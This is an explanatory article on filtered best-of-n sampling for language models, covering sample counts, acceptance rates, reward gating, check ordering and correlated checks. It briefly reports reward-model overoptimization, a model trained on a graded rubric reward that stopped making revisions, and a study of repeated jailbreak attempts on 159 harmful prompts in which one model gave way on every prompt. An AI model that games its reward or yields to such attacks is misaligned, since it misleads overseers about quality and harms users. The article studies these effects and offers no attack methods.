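# Filtered best-of-n: sample counts, acceptance rates and pressure on the reward model

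## What is filtered best-of-n?

Filtered best-of-n is a method for getting a better response from a language model without retraining it. The system generates many responses to the same prompt, discards any that fail one of several pass-or-fail tests, and returns the remaining response that a second model scores highest. This method combines two simpler ones. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines plain best-of-n, which has no filter, as drawing n independent samples, ranking them by a reward function and keeping the top one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies a method in which the system keeps generating responses until a test accepts one, with no ranking.

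For a single prompt, the combined procedure goes like this:

1. Draw N responses independently from the base model, meaning the language model as it stands before any filtering or ranking. N is the pool size.
2. Run k checks on each response. A check is any test that accepts or rejects one response, such as a unit test, a format rule or another model acting as judge.
3. Discard every response that fails even one check. The responses that remain are the survivors, and m, the survivor count, is how many there are.
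4. Score each survivor with a reward model, a model that developers have trained to predict, as a single number, how good a response is.
5. Return the survivor with the highest score.

Checks can be simple. For code, Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, test only whether a program parses, imports without an error and runs once on sample arguments. A check can also apply a threshold to a score. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, filter with a safety model that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and a threshold on that number determines whether a candidate passes.

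The acceptance probability, p, is the chance that one response from the base model passes all the checks on a given prompt, so the number of survivors, m, is on average N times p. Suppose the pool is 64 and there are four checks on a short written answer. On its own, a length limit would accept 0.9 of the base model's responses, a format rule 0.8, a content filter 0.7, and a model judging factual support 0.5. If the checks pass and fail independently of one another, p is the product of the four rates, 0.252. Applied in that order, the checks shrink the pool from 64 to about 58, then 46, 32 and finally 16. A different order would change the amount of computation but not the survivors, since a response has to pass all four checks. The example assumes independence for simplicity, but real checks often overlap. For instance, a program that does not parse will also fail its unit tests.

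The reward model ranks about 16 responses by a proxy for true quality, which nobody can read directly off a response. Wachi and colleagues define the problem as having a true reward function and a true safety function, both unknown, with only a learned stand-in for each available to the system. Experimenters usually substitute a stronger "gold" reward model or a set of known correct answers for true quality so that they have something to measure against. Overoptimization means selecting so hard on the reward model's score that true quality lags behind the score or falls.

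Researchers use KL divergence to measure how far a selection method has moved the output from the base model. Each response has a ratio, its probability under the method divided by its probability under the base model, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the responses the method returns. It is zero if the method changes nothing. If every response the method can return has become exactly twice as likely, it is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Filtering and ranking both add to the divergence. Beirami and colleagues note that a small divergence is desirable because it implies that the base model's capabilities have largely survived.

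### When to stop drawing

The five steps above follow the fixed-pool rule of drawing N responses and ranking however many survive. Wachi and colleagues analyse this version, and Ramesh and Huang run it with 8 candidates per coding task. The designer knows the number of draws in advance but not the number of survivors, which depends partly on luck but more on the prompt. With a pool of 64, a prompt where p is 0.252 leaves about 16 responses to rank. A harder prompt where p is 0.02 leaves about one, and with only one response to choose from, the reward model's score makes no difference.

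Under the fixed-survivor rule, the system keeps drawing until m responses have survived, and only then ranks them. The number of draws therefore varies by prompt. The same kind of stopping rule is used to make training data. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined a widely used set of synthetic solutions to competition mathematics problems and found no correct response for 51.1% of the hardest problems. They attributed this to the usual practice of drawing equally often for every problem. Their alternative draws until each problem has 40 correct responses, with a cap on total draws in case a problem is rarely or never solved. It produced at least one correct response for 99.1% of the hardest problems, compared with 62.9% for a baseline that followed the usual practice. Some problems reached the cap first, so the hardest problems averaged 37.1 correct responses rather than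 40. Tong and colleagues keep all the correct responses without ranking them, so their work is evidence about the stopping rule and not about the reward model.

The variant that needs the least compute returns the first response that passes and uses no reward model. Stroebl and colleagues study this method and separate it from the other two by distinguishing verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate by itself, from ranking, which picks the best of several. If the draws are independent, the first response to pass has the same distribution as a survivor picked at random from a fixed pool, because both follow the base model's output distribution conditional on passing. A random survivor is therefore a good baseline for measuring what the ranking contributes. Ramesh and Huang included this baseline in their coding tests, and filtering plus scoring beat it for all four code-writing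 models, though on only 25 tasks.

### When nothing survives

If no sample in a fixed pool passes the filter, or a fixed-survivor run reaches its cap without finding one that does, the system has to abstain, draw again or fall back on something else. Wachi and colleagues have it abstain. Ramesh and Huang do too, and leave the calling program to resample, fall back or escalate.

Drawing again makes sense if p is small but not if it is zero, and an empty pool alone does not show which is true. The fallback could be a stock refusal, a stronger model or a person. It could also be the highest-scoring rejected response, but someone should at least disclose that the response failed the checks.

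Abstention also has a downside. With one of Ramesh and Huang's code-writing models, DeepSeek-Coder-33B, no candidate passed the checks on 12% of the tasks. Abstentions counted as non-working code, and for that model alone, a method with no checks, which took the candidate that a judge model rated highest, did better. With another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, the abstention rate was 16%, but it fell to 4% when Ramesh and Huang gave the model a summary of which checks had failed and let it revise once. Three of the four tasks on which it had abstained needed only a missing import. An empty pool can thus result from one small mistake that the base model repeats in every draw, which more draws from the same prompt would be slow to fix.

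### A gate on the reward

Filtered best-of-n looks like two stages, but one can write it as ordinary best-of-N with a different reward. Let r(y) be the reward model's score for a response y, and define a gated reward:

$$\tilde r(y)=\begin{cases} r(y) & \text{if } y \text{ passes all } k \text{ checks}\\ -\infty & \text{if } y \text{ fails any check}\end{cases}$$

If at least one response survives the filter, ranking all N responses by the gated reward puts the survivor with the highest r first, because survivors have finite scores and failures score minus infinity. The two-stage procedure returns the same response. The two methods differ only when there are no survivors. Every response then ties at minus infinity, and plain best-of-N would return an arbitrary failure, while the filtered version can abstain. Beirami and colleagues derive the output probabilities of best-of-n on the assumption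 that no two responses share a score, which the gate breaks by design. These ties don't affect which survivor wins, but they do matter for calculating the KL divergence exactly.

The common alternative is to add the checks into the score. Suppose each passed check adds one point to the reward model's score. Response A has a reward score of 7.5 and passes every check except factual support, so its total is 10.5. Response B has a reward score of 6 and passes all four checks, so its total is 10. Adding the checks into the score selects A, while the gate rejects A and selects B. In general, under the summed score, a response that fails one check beats one that passes them all whenever its lead in reward score exceeds the weight of the check.

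If all reward scores lie within a range of width R and each check has a weight greater than R, the weighted sum picks the same sample as the gate whenever at least one sample passes every check. But many reward models have no fixed upper limit on their scores, so no finite weight guarantees this for them.

Developers of rubric rewards, which score a response against a checklist of criteria, have repeatedly run into this problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes it for the standard weighted sum, where a response that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost reward on easier ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, therefore multiply the sum by zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more. Their sum cannot go below zero, so a zero has the same effect as minus infinity.

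The evidence that gating helps is real but somewhat indirect. The closest to a selection setting is an offline comparison in *FACES* (2026), a paper on emotional-support conversation. Among the candidates that a weighted sum ranked in the top quarter, 2.4% were critical failures, and among those that a gated score ranked there, none were. That 2.4% is 11 candidates. A geometric mean also brought the rate to zero, as did a third rule called Tchebycheff aggregation, so the comparison counts against plain addition more than it counts for gates in particular. (In a geometric mean, one factor near zero drags down the whole product, which is most of the way to a veto.)

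Other results come from reinforcement learning, where a model trains against the reward for many steps and has far more opportunity to exploit it than selection from a pool of 64 responses allows. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) compared using rubrics to accept or reject groups of responses with including the same rubrics in the reward as a graded score. The graded score did worse on both tasks. On one of them, paragraph revision, the model also ended up making no revisions.

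The effect of a gate depends on where it is applied. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports a reward that gated each reasoning step on logic and factuality, averaged the steps, and added the average to a final-outcome score weighted by 3. The gate had no measurable effect. A failed step lowered one term of the sum, and the other terms could make up for it. The paper's remedy was to move the constraint out of the sum and into the selection decision, where filtered best-of-n also applies it.

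The sum can still be better than a gate. A gate rejects any response that fails a single check, so one unreliable check can throw out the best response in the pool, and a near miss is treated the same as a complete failure. Ramesh and Huang have a sensible rule for deciding which properties to gate. A property becomes a hard check only if a pass is trustworthy and a violation would invalidate the response whatever its other merits. Anything graded, like a robot arm's clearance from a fragile object, goes into the score.

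### Where developers use it

Filtered best-of-n uses more computing at answer time to produce better answers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system that does this for programming contests. AlphaCode 2 generates up to a million code samples per problem, runs each on the example test in the problem statement, and discards those that do not compile or that print the wrong output. This removes about 95% of the samples on average, so the acceptance rate p is roughly 0.05 and about 50,000 of a million samples remain.

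After that, AlphaCode 2 departs from the textbook procedure because a contestant may submit more than once. It groups the remaining programs by how they behave on newly generated inputs and keeps the 10 largest groups. A scoring model, fine-tuned to estimate correctness, then picks the best program from each group, for up to 10 submissions. The samples also come from a family of fine-tuned models with randomized settings rather than a single base model. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 contest problems, compared with 25% for its predecessor. The underlying model was also new, so selection doesn't account for all of the gain.

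Anthropic used a procedure closer to the plain version for the "high compute" coding results it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It sampled several attempts at each software fix, discarded patches that broke the visible regression tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The model scored 82.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, with this procedure and 77.2% without it. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from the filter and how much from the scoring model.

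The other use is choosing training examples. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which developers generate several completions for each prompt, rank them with a reward model, and fine-tune the original model on the top ones. Best-of-n generates and scores completions the same way but doesn't change the model's weights. If completions must pass checks before the reward model scores them, the step that produces the training data becomes filtered best-of-n, run once per prompt.

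When building training data, developers must also choose whether to keep the best completion for each prompt or the best completions overall. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four completions each, keeping the top five overall takes two completions from one prompt and none from another, whose best completion scored only 0.6. Filtering can also leave prompts unevenly represented, since those with a low p contribute few completions or none. Stroebl and colleagues warn that imperfect checks leave mislabeled examples in the data. These errors last longer than they would at answer time, because a wrong response that passes the checks becomes an example for the model to imitate instead of affecting only one answer.

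## How many samples does a stack of checks require?

The number of samples depends on the acceptance probability p, which falls quickly as a designer adds checks. Suppose that passing one check tells nothing about passing another. (Real checks are often correlated, which can move p a long way from the independent figure.) If check i accepts a fraction r_i of the base model's responses, it also accepts that fraction of whatever the other checks let through, so the fraction that passes all k checks is the product:

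$$p = r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_k$$

When every check has the same pass rate r, this is r to the power k. The table gives p for some round numbers, with the average number of draws per survivor in brackets.

| Pass rate of each check | 5 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 (1.7) | 0.35 (2.9) | 0.12 (8.2) |
| 0.8 | 0.33 (3.1) | 0.11 (9.3) | 0.012 (87) |
| 0.5 | 0.031 (32) | 0.00098 (1,024) | 0.00000095 (about 1 million) |

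Each new check with acceptance rate r multiplies the number of draws by 1/r. A check that accepts 90% of responses increases the number of draws by 11%, and one that accepts half of them doubles it. Ten checks at 0.9 therefore reject fewer responses than two checks at 0.5. A stack of 20 checks would match the overall acceptance rate p of 0.252 from the earlier four-check example only if each check accepted about 93% of responses.

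### Waiting for one survivor

Let W be the average number of draws until a response survives. The system always makes at least one draw. That draw fails with probability 1 − p, and because the draws are independent, the average number of further draws needed is then W again. So W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. At p = 0.252, W is just under 4.

A designer who plans for the average will often end up with nothing. All N draws fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one survivor is 1 − (1 − p)^N. To keep the chance of an empty pool down to some value d, set (1 − p)^N equal to d and solve for N:

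$$N = \frac{\ln d}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For p = 0.252 and d = 0.05 this comes to 10.3, so the pool needs 11 samples, which give a 95.9% chance of at least one survivor. When p is small, N is close to 3/p for a 95% chance and 4.6/p for a 99% chance. Since the average number of draws needed to get a survivor is 1/p, a 95% chance takes about three times the average. With 20 checks that each have a pass rate of 0.8, a 95% chance takes 259 draws.

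The same formula limits what a designer can conclude from an empty pool. A prompt with p = 0.045 yields an average of one survivor per 22 draws, yet more than 5% of its pools of 64 would be empty.

Most systems would cap the number of draws. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable solvers, derives the average number of draws under a cap of T as (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p. With a cap of 11, a prompt at p = 0.252 uses 3.8 draws on average, slightly fewer than without the cap. A prompt at p = 0.004 averages 10.8 draws instead of 250, but the system abstains on it about 96% of the time.

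Drawing samples blindly and filtering them afterwards takes an average of 1/p draws per accepted sample. Steering the generator can avoid much of this sampling. In *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, Jaiswal and Farooque (2026) cut the sampling needed per accepted image more than fiftyfold for images with a base pass rate of 1.7%.

### Waiting for sixteen

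Waiting for m survivors amounts to m separate waits placed end to end, so the average total is m/p. A single wait has variance (1 − p)/p², and since the waits are independent their variances add:

$$\text{mean draws}=\frac{m}{p},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{m(1-p)}{p^2}$$

Getting 16 survivors at p = 0.252 takes 63.5 draws on average, with a standard deviation of 13.7, which is why the running example uses a pool of 64. But the number of survivors in a fixed pool of 64 varies. It follows a binomial distribution with a mean of about 16 and a standard deviation of about 3.5, so only 56% of pools yield at least 16 survivors.

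To have 16 survivors with 95% probability, the designer needs the smallest N for which

$$\sum_{j=16}^{N}\binom{N}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{N-j}\;\ge\;0.95$$

At N = 87 the sum is 94.8%, and at N = 88 it is 95.4%, so the answer is 88. (A normal approximation from the mean and variance gives 86, slightly too few, because long waits are more common than a bell curve implies.)

The safety margin shrinks relative to the average number of draws as m grows. A 95% chance of getting one survivor takes 11 draws, 2.8 times the average of 4. For sixteen survivors, it takes 88 draws, 1.4 times the average of 63.5. The standard deviation of the number of draws, divided by its mean, is the square root of (1 − p)/m, which falls as m grows because good and bad luck cancel out over a longer run.

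The fixed-survivor rule takes 63.5 draws on average and always yields 16 survivors unless a cap on draws stops it first. A fixed pool of 88 draws still yields fewer than 16 survivors in 4.6% of cases, but the system can generate all 88 at once instead of waiting to see how many more it needs. The larger pool also gives the reward model more survivors to rank, 22 on average.

### Why an average pass rate misleads

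These formulas all use the value of p for a single prompt. A designer is more likely to know the average p over many prompts, and using that average can give answers that are wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

Suppose that half the prompts have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0.004. The average p is 0.252, the same as in the running example. The easy prompts need an average of 2 draws per survivor and the hard ones need 250, so the mean wait is 126 draws. Dividing 1 by the average p gives only about 4. This shortcut never overestimates the mean wait, because 1/p curves upward, and it is exact only if every prompt has the same p.

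The pool-size formula fails just as badly with the mixed prompts. When every prompt had p = 0.252, 11 draws gave a 95.9% chance of a survivor. With the mixed prompts, 11 draws produce a survivor 52% of the time, and 64 draws do so only 61% of the time. Reaching 95% across the whole set takes 575 draws per prompt, and nearly all of them are wasted on prompts that needed two or three.

The average survivor count is perhaps the most misleading figure, because a pool of 64 still yields 16 survivors on average even though the easy half of the prompts gets about 32 and the hard half gets 0.26. On the hard half, 77% of pools are empty and another 20% hold a single survivor, so the reward model has two or more responses to choose from in only about 3% of them. On the easy half, it ranks twice as many responses as the designer intended.

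### Measured coverage curves

Real benchmarks show the same pattern. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from a range of models and measured coverage, the fraction of problems that at least one sample solved. Coverage, also called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^N averaged over problems, with correctness as the only check. They checked code with unit tests, formal mathematics with a proof checker, and word problems against the known answer.

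Their best-known result comes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250, beating the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43%. Coverage would have risen much faster if the issues were equally difficult. With p = 0.159 for every issue, five attempts would solve 58% of them and 250 would solve practically all, but Brown and colleagues measured 29.6% at five attempts. The gap between measured coverage and the equal-difficulty prediction is even wider for the small model Gemma-2B on programming-contest problems. Its coverage rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000, whereas a uniform p of 0.0002 would have given about 86%.

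Brown and colleagues found that a curve of the form exp(aN^b), with a and b fitted separately for each model and task, described most of their data, though it did poorly on some of the formal mathematics. The fit was empirical, and in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained why it is puzzling. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. Yet when these exponential curves are averaged over a benchmark, the shortfall in coverage falls only as a power of N, which is far slower.

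The answer lies in the problems with very small p. After N draws, a problem with p well above 1/N has almost certainly yielded a success, and a problem with p well below 1/N almost certainly hasn't. So the share still unsolved is roughly the share with p under 1/N. If f(p) is the density of pass rates across problems, and it behaves like cp^(α−1) near zero, then for large N

$$1-\text{coverage}(N)=\int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp\;\approx\; c\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,N^{-\alpha}$$

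where Γ(α), the gamma function, is a constant once α is fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires a tail of this shape. They then checked both halves of the explanation on existing data, from the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and from attempts to break the safeguards of several commercial and open models with 159 harmful prompts. Each problem's own failure rate fell exponentially, and the distribution of p had the predicted tail in the cases that followed a power law. The one exception helps the case. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave way on every harmful prompt within the sampling budget, so it had no tail of near-impossible prompts, and its average improved faster than any power law.

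The exponent α determines how many draws the last prompts need. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, measured it at 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. With a single fixed p, each halving of the chance of an empty pool takes the same number of extra draws, but under a power law it multiplies the number of draws by 2^(1/α), as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out. For α = 0.34, that multiple is 7.7. If 100 draws per prompt leave 10% of prompts without a survivor, getting down to 5% takes about 770 draws per prompt, and 2.5% takes about 5,900.

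If α is 1 or less, the mean wait is infinite, because the hardest prompts contribute so much to the average of 1/p that it diverges. On a finite benchmark where every problem has some chance of success, the average is finite, but a handful of problems largely determine it. A different sample of problems could give a very different average, so a measured mean wait is an unstable basis for a sampling budget.

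This makes an uncapped fixed-survivor rule inefficient. Meir and colleagues analyse the version with m = 1, where the system keeps attempting each problem until it solves it, then moves to the next. Over a large workload with α below 1, the number of solved problems grows as the total number of attempts to the power α. At α = 0.34, ten times as many attempts solve only about 2.2 times as many problems. They also reanalysed the SWE-bench Lite samples that Brown and colleagues had released. Giving each unsolved issue one attempt per round, instead of finishing one issue before starting the next, reached the same coverage with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. The model and the samples were identical, so the reduction comes entirely from not spending long runs of attempts on issues with a tiny p.

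The absolute figures from 2024 are well out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores much higher without selection, though on a different subset of issues. But a higher average p doesn't guarantee fewer problems with very low p. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes a finding by several groups that training a model to reason step by step raises its success rate on one attempt but often lowers its coverage over many attempts. Such training seems to raise p on problems the model already solved fairly often and lower it on some that it solved only rarely. A designer who switches to a model with a higher single-attempt score could therefore end up with more empty pools at large N.

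For some prompts, p may be exactly zero, which *When More Sampling Hurts* treats as a limit of the model's capability that sampling cannot fix. Even a very large pool may not distinguish these prompts from difficult ones. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on the programming-contest problems, and none of the models solved any problem, even with 10,000 samples per problem. For a single problem, 10,000 failures show only that p is probably below 0.0003.

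The practical remedy is to estimate the spread of p as well as its average. A pilot run with n samples per prompt cannot distinguish pass rates between zero and 1/n, but it shows how many prompts fall in that range. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the pilot counts, including that lowest bin, and use it to predict coverage at much larger N. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the coverage curve. All of this evidence concerns tests of correctness or of whether an attack succeeded. A designer would have to measure the distribution of p separately for a stack that also includes a format rule and a content filter.

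### Which check to run first

Both drawing samples and checking them take compute, and a check that calls another language model can take as much as generating the response. A response that fails one check doesn't need the rest, so the order of the checks affects the total compute.

If check i costs c_i and passes a fraction r_i, the expected checking cost per response is

$$C = c_1 + r_1c_2 + r_1r_2c_3+\cdots$$

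since the system runs each check only on what the earlier ones let through. Take a check that passes 0.9 of responses at a cost of 1, and another that passes 0.5 at a cost of 3. Starting with the cheap one costs 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 per response. Starting with the expensive one costs 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. The expensive check wins here because it rejects five times as many responses for three times the price.

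A stack of checks uses the least compute when the checks run in increasing order of c/(1 − r), the compute a check uses per response divided by its rejection rate. In the example, this ratio is 10 for the check that uses less compute and 6 for the one that uses more, so the second should run first. To see why the rule holds, suppose a and b are neighbouring checks. Swapping them doesn't affect the other checks, because the same responses pass both in either order. For each response that reaches the pair, running a first uses c_a + r_a c_b, and running b first uses c_b + r_b c_a. The first sum is smaller exactly when c_a/(1 − r_a) is smaller than c_b/(1 − r_b). Any sequence that breaks the rule has two neighbours in the wrong order, so swapping them reduces the total compute, and repeated swaps lead to the sorted sequence.

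The rule is much older than language models. Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, recounts that Price posed the problem in 1959 for acceptance inspection, where an inspector runs a series of tests on each item. Price proposed comparing every possible order, which would mean 3.6 million orders for ten checks. Mitten then proved that sorting by the ratio was enough. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) credits Mitten (1960), Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969) with finding the result independently. The problem's many names may partly explain the repeated discovery. *Max-Throughput for (Conservative) k-of-n Testing* (2011) lists pipelined filter ordering, selection ordering and satisficing search.

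Hellerstein and Stonebraker's 1993 paper *Predicate Migration* sorts the conditions in a database query by (r − 1)/c, which produces the same order, and traces the proof to W. E. Smith's 1956 work on job scheduling. Its first example is a search for satellite maps from a particular week and channel with more than 1% snow cover, which had to be measured by an image-analysis program. Checking the week and channel before the snow cover cut the search from 20 minutes to about 3 seconds.

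The compute saved by ordering the checks well depends on how much they differ in compute use. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the length limit and the format rule in the running example each take 1 unit of compute per response, the content filter takes 20, and the model that judges factual support takes 200. Dividing each figure by the fraction of responses the check rejects gives 10 for the length limit, 5 for the format rule, 67 for the content filter and 400 for the judge. The format rule therefore goes first and the judge last, even though the judge rejects the most. Checking in this order takes an average of 117 units per response, compared with 211 in the reverse order.

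The cost that matters to the designer is the cost per survivor, which averages (g + C)/p if generating a response costs g. Grieshop uses a similar measure, the expected cost per successful trainee in an army training course. In the example with two checks, p is 0.45. If g is 20, each survivor costs 52.2 with the better order and 52.7 with the worse one, a saving of less than 1%. Reordering is worthwhile mainly when a check costs a lot relative to generation, as with a large judge model and short responses.

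Practical constraints can prevent a simple sort. Unit tests cannot run on a program that doesn't parse, for instance, so some orders are impossible. *Time-critical testing and search problems* reports that efficient algorithms exist for a broad class of such constraints. Running checks one at a time also takes longer than running them all at once, and if several share a set-up step, such as starting a sandbox, running them as a group can avoid repeating it. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reviews this batch version and notes that finding the best order becomes NP-complete once the tests are dependent, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

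The rule needs pass rates, which vary between inputs, just as p does. *Larch* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies database filters that are language-model calls, such as one that checks whether a document is a research paper. Two earlier systems estimated one pass rate per filter from a sample and applied it to every document. Larch predicts a separate pass rate for each document and filter, and it used 6% to 30% fewer tokens in total. A simpler variant of Larch, which only predicted pass rates and then computed the order that would use the fewest tokens, did better than one that learned the whole ordering policy by trial and error. *Compositional Online Learning for Semantic Data Processing Systems* (2026) also concludes that good estimates of the pass rates matter more than a cleverer planner. Both papers filter stored documents rather than fresh responses to a prompt. Filtered best-of-n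 has an advantage over a database because every response in the pool answers the same prompt. The first few dozen results therefore show which checks reject the most, and the system can reorder the checks for the rest of the pool.

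## What if the checks are correlated or make mistakes?

The product rule assumes that passing one check is unrelated to passing another. When real checks break that assumption, p and the number of draws both change. Checks can also make the same mistakes. If two checks miss the same bad responses, the second removes little that the first did not, so a larger share of the survivors are bad than if their mistakes were independent.

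### Limits on the overall pass rate

If a designer knows only the individual pass rates, p can lie anywhere in this range:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; r_1+r_2+\cdots+r_k-(k-1)\bigr)\;\le\; p\;\le\;\min(r_1,r_2,\ldots,r_k)$$

The upper limit holds because any response that passes the whole stack must also pass its strictest check. The lower limit comes from adding up the rejection rates, because a stack rejects the most responses when none of them fails more than one check. Aksu proves the same two limits for a chain of steps that must all succeed.

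For the running example, with pass rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, p can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so a pool of 64 could yield between 0 and 32 survivors on average. The figure of 16 assumes the checks are independent. The range is narrow if every check rejects very few responses. Ten checks that each pass 99% of responses give a p between 0.90 and 0.99. The product, 0.904, is close to the bottom of that range, so the product rule gives nearly the worst case for a stack of lenient checks.

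Overlapping failures raise p above the product. Suppose that half of the base model's responses to a prompt are tidy and half ramble, and that each of four checks passes 95% of the tidy ones and 45% of the rambling ones. Each check passes 70% of responses overall, so the product rule gives 0.24. The true figure is

$$p=\tfrac12(0.95^4)+\tfrac12(0.45^4)=0.43$$

and a survivor takes 2.3 draws on average, not 4.2. The checks are independent within each half. The correlation comes entirely from mixing the two halves, since a response that has passed one check is probably tidy and will probably pass the others.

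If two checks conflict, so that passing one makes passing the other less likely, p is lower than the product rule gives. For two checks that each pass half the responses, p is then below 0.25. If a stack contains both a 50-word maximum and a 150-word minimum, p is zero, so no response will pass however large the pool is.

### Measured joint pass rates

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, looked for such conflicts among 22 instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a required heading. They tested all 231 pairs and compared the rate at which a model satisfied both instructions with the product of the two separate rates. Fifteen pairs were logically impossible to satisfy together. Of the other 216, about 12% failed significantly more often than the product predicted. That percentage is rough, because the confidence interval printed beside it,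 4.6% to 11.6%, doesn't contain it, and the count depends on the choice of significance rule. Some individual conflicts are clear, though. A response can have both exactly five bullet points and a section headed "Assumptions", but the joint success rate for that pair was zero.

The instruction to output valid JSON, a structured data format, caused the most trouble because it was incompatible with nine others. In one prompt with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON and so failed four of the remaining seven, including a rule that all text be lowercase. A designer can find such conflicts before sampling by comparing the checks in pairs.

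If the conflicts are removed in advance, the product rule works well when each pass rate is measured with all the instructions present. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) built a writing benchmark with up to ten compatible instructions per prompt and a coding benchmark with up to six. They predicted how often a model would follow every instruction by multiplying its success rates on the individual instructions. On the writing benchmark, using rates measured with each instruction alone in the prompt gave average errors of 0.21 for five instructions and 0.34 for ten. Using rates measured with all the instructions present reduced the errors to 0.04 and 0.02.

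The difference arises because the base model usually sees the rules it has to satisfy, so adding a rule changes the responses as well as the filter. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a line-length limit 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 97% to 2%. A designer should therefore measure each check's pass rate on responses to the full prompt. Even then, a small absolute error can matter if p is low. For example, predicting 0.04 when the true value is 0.02 halves the estimated number of draws.

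An earlier Japanese-language paper from the same group, *大規模言語モデルにおける複数の指示追従成功率を個々の指示追従成功率から推定する* (原田, 山崎 and colleagues, 2025), reports a similar result for GPT-4o with three instructions. The model followed all three 61.9% of the time, and the product of the individual success rates, measured with the instructions given together, was 60.9%. The paper suggests that the successes are nearly independent probably because the benchmark leaves out contradictory instructions and because few instructions matter at any given point in a response. For example, a licence notice affects only the top of a program, and a rule about variable names matters only where the program defines a variable.

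Newer models show the same pattern on a harder test. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models prompts with one to twelve constraints out of a set of 36 and checked every response with fixed rules. With eight constraints, the models satisfied each one 40.7% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time. Raising the average to the eighth power would give 0.08%, which is about 75 times too low. As in the tidy-and-rambling example, the average combines different success rates, here ranging from 12% to 80% across models, and the best models account for much of the joint success. Under the product rule, GPT-5.5, at 80.2% per constraint, would satisfy all eight 17% of the time.

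To remove this effect, Vasileva measured the correlation between pairs of constraints separately for each model and number of constraints. The average was only 0.07. The highest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the response. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both an acrostic constraint and an exact sentence count. Only one pair had a negative correlation, but this doesn't show that conflicts are rare, because the benchmark discarded incompatible combinations in advance (about 98% of candidates at twelve constraints). Anand and Chattaraj did no such screening.

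Some models were much further from independence than that average suggests. Across all prompt sizes, Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 42.1% of individual constraints and Llama 3.1 405B satisfied 46.4%. But Gemini satisfied every constraint on 39.4% of prompts, and Llama on only 12.4%. Vasileva attributes such gaps to differences in how strongly each model's failures are correlated. Refusals are one plausible source of correlation, because a refusal fails many checks at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed. So pass rates measured on one model may give the wrong p for another, even if both models pass individual checks at similar rates.

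Vasileva also had three models answer each prompt five times. At best, this raised the share of prompts with a fully compliant response by 22 to 24 percentage points, whereas the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N predicted 51 to 54. The five responses to a prompt nearly always differed in wording but tended to fail together, so using an average p in the formula again overestimated the gain.

### How much a passed check improves the odds

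A response can pass a check without having the property the check is meant to test. In Vasileva's benchmark, one constraint required blocks of code, and 82.4% of the responses that passed it contained empty blocks. The program applied the rule correctly, but the rule was a poor measure of what a user would want.

Let g be the chance that a response from the base model is good on a given prompt. A check has a true-accept rate t, the chance that it passes a good response, and a false-accept rate f, the chance that it passes a bad one. A fraction gt of all responses are good and pass, and a fraction (1 − g)f are bad and pass. Bayes' rule then gives the share of good responses among those that pass:

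$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{gt}{gt+(1-g)f}$$

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of good responses to bad ones. Dividing gt by (1 − g)f gives

$$\text{odds after the check}=\frac{g}{1-g}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

so a check multiplies the odds by its true-accept rate over its false-accept rate. Aksu calls this the verification odds law. If a second check's mistakes are independent of the first's once the quality of the response is fixed, it multiplies the odds again by its own ratio.

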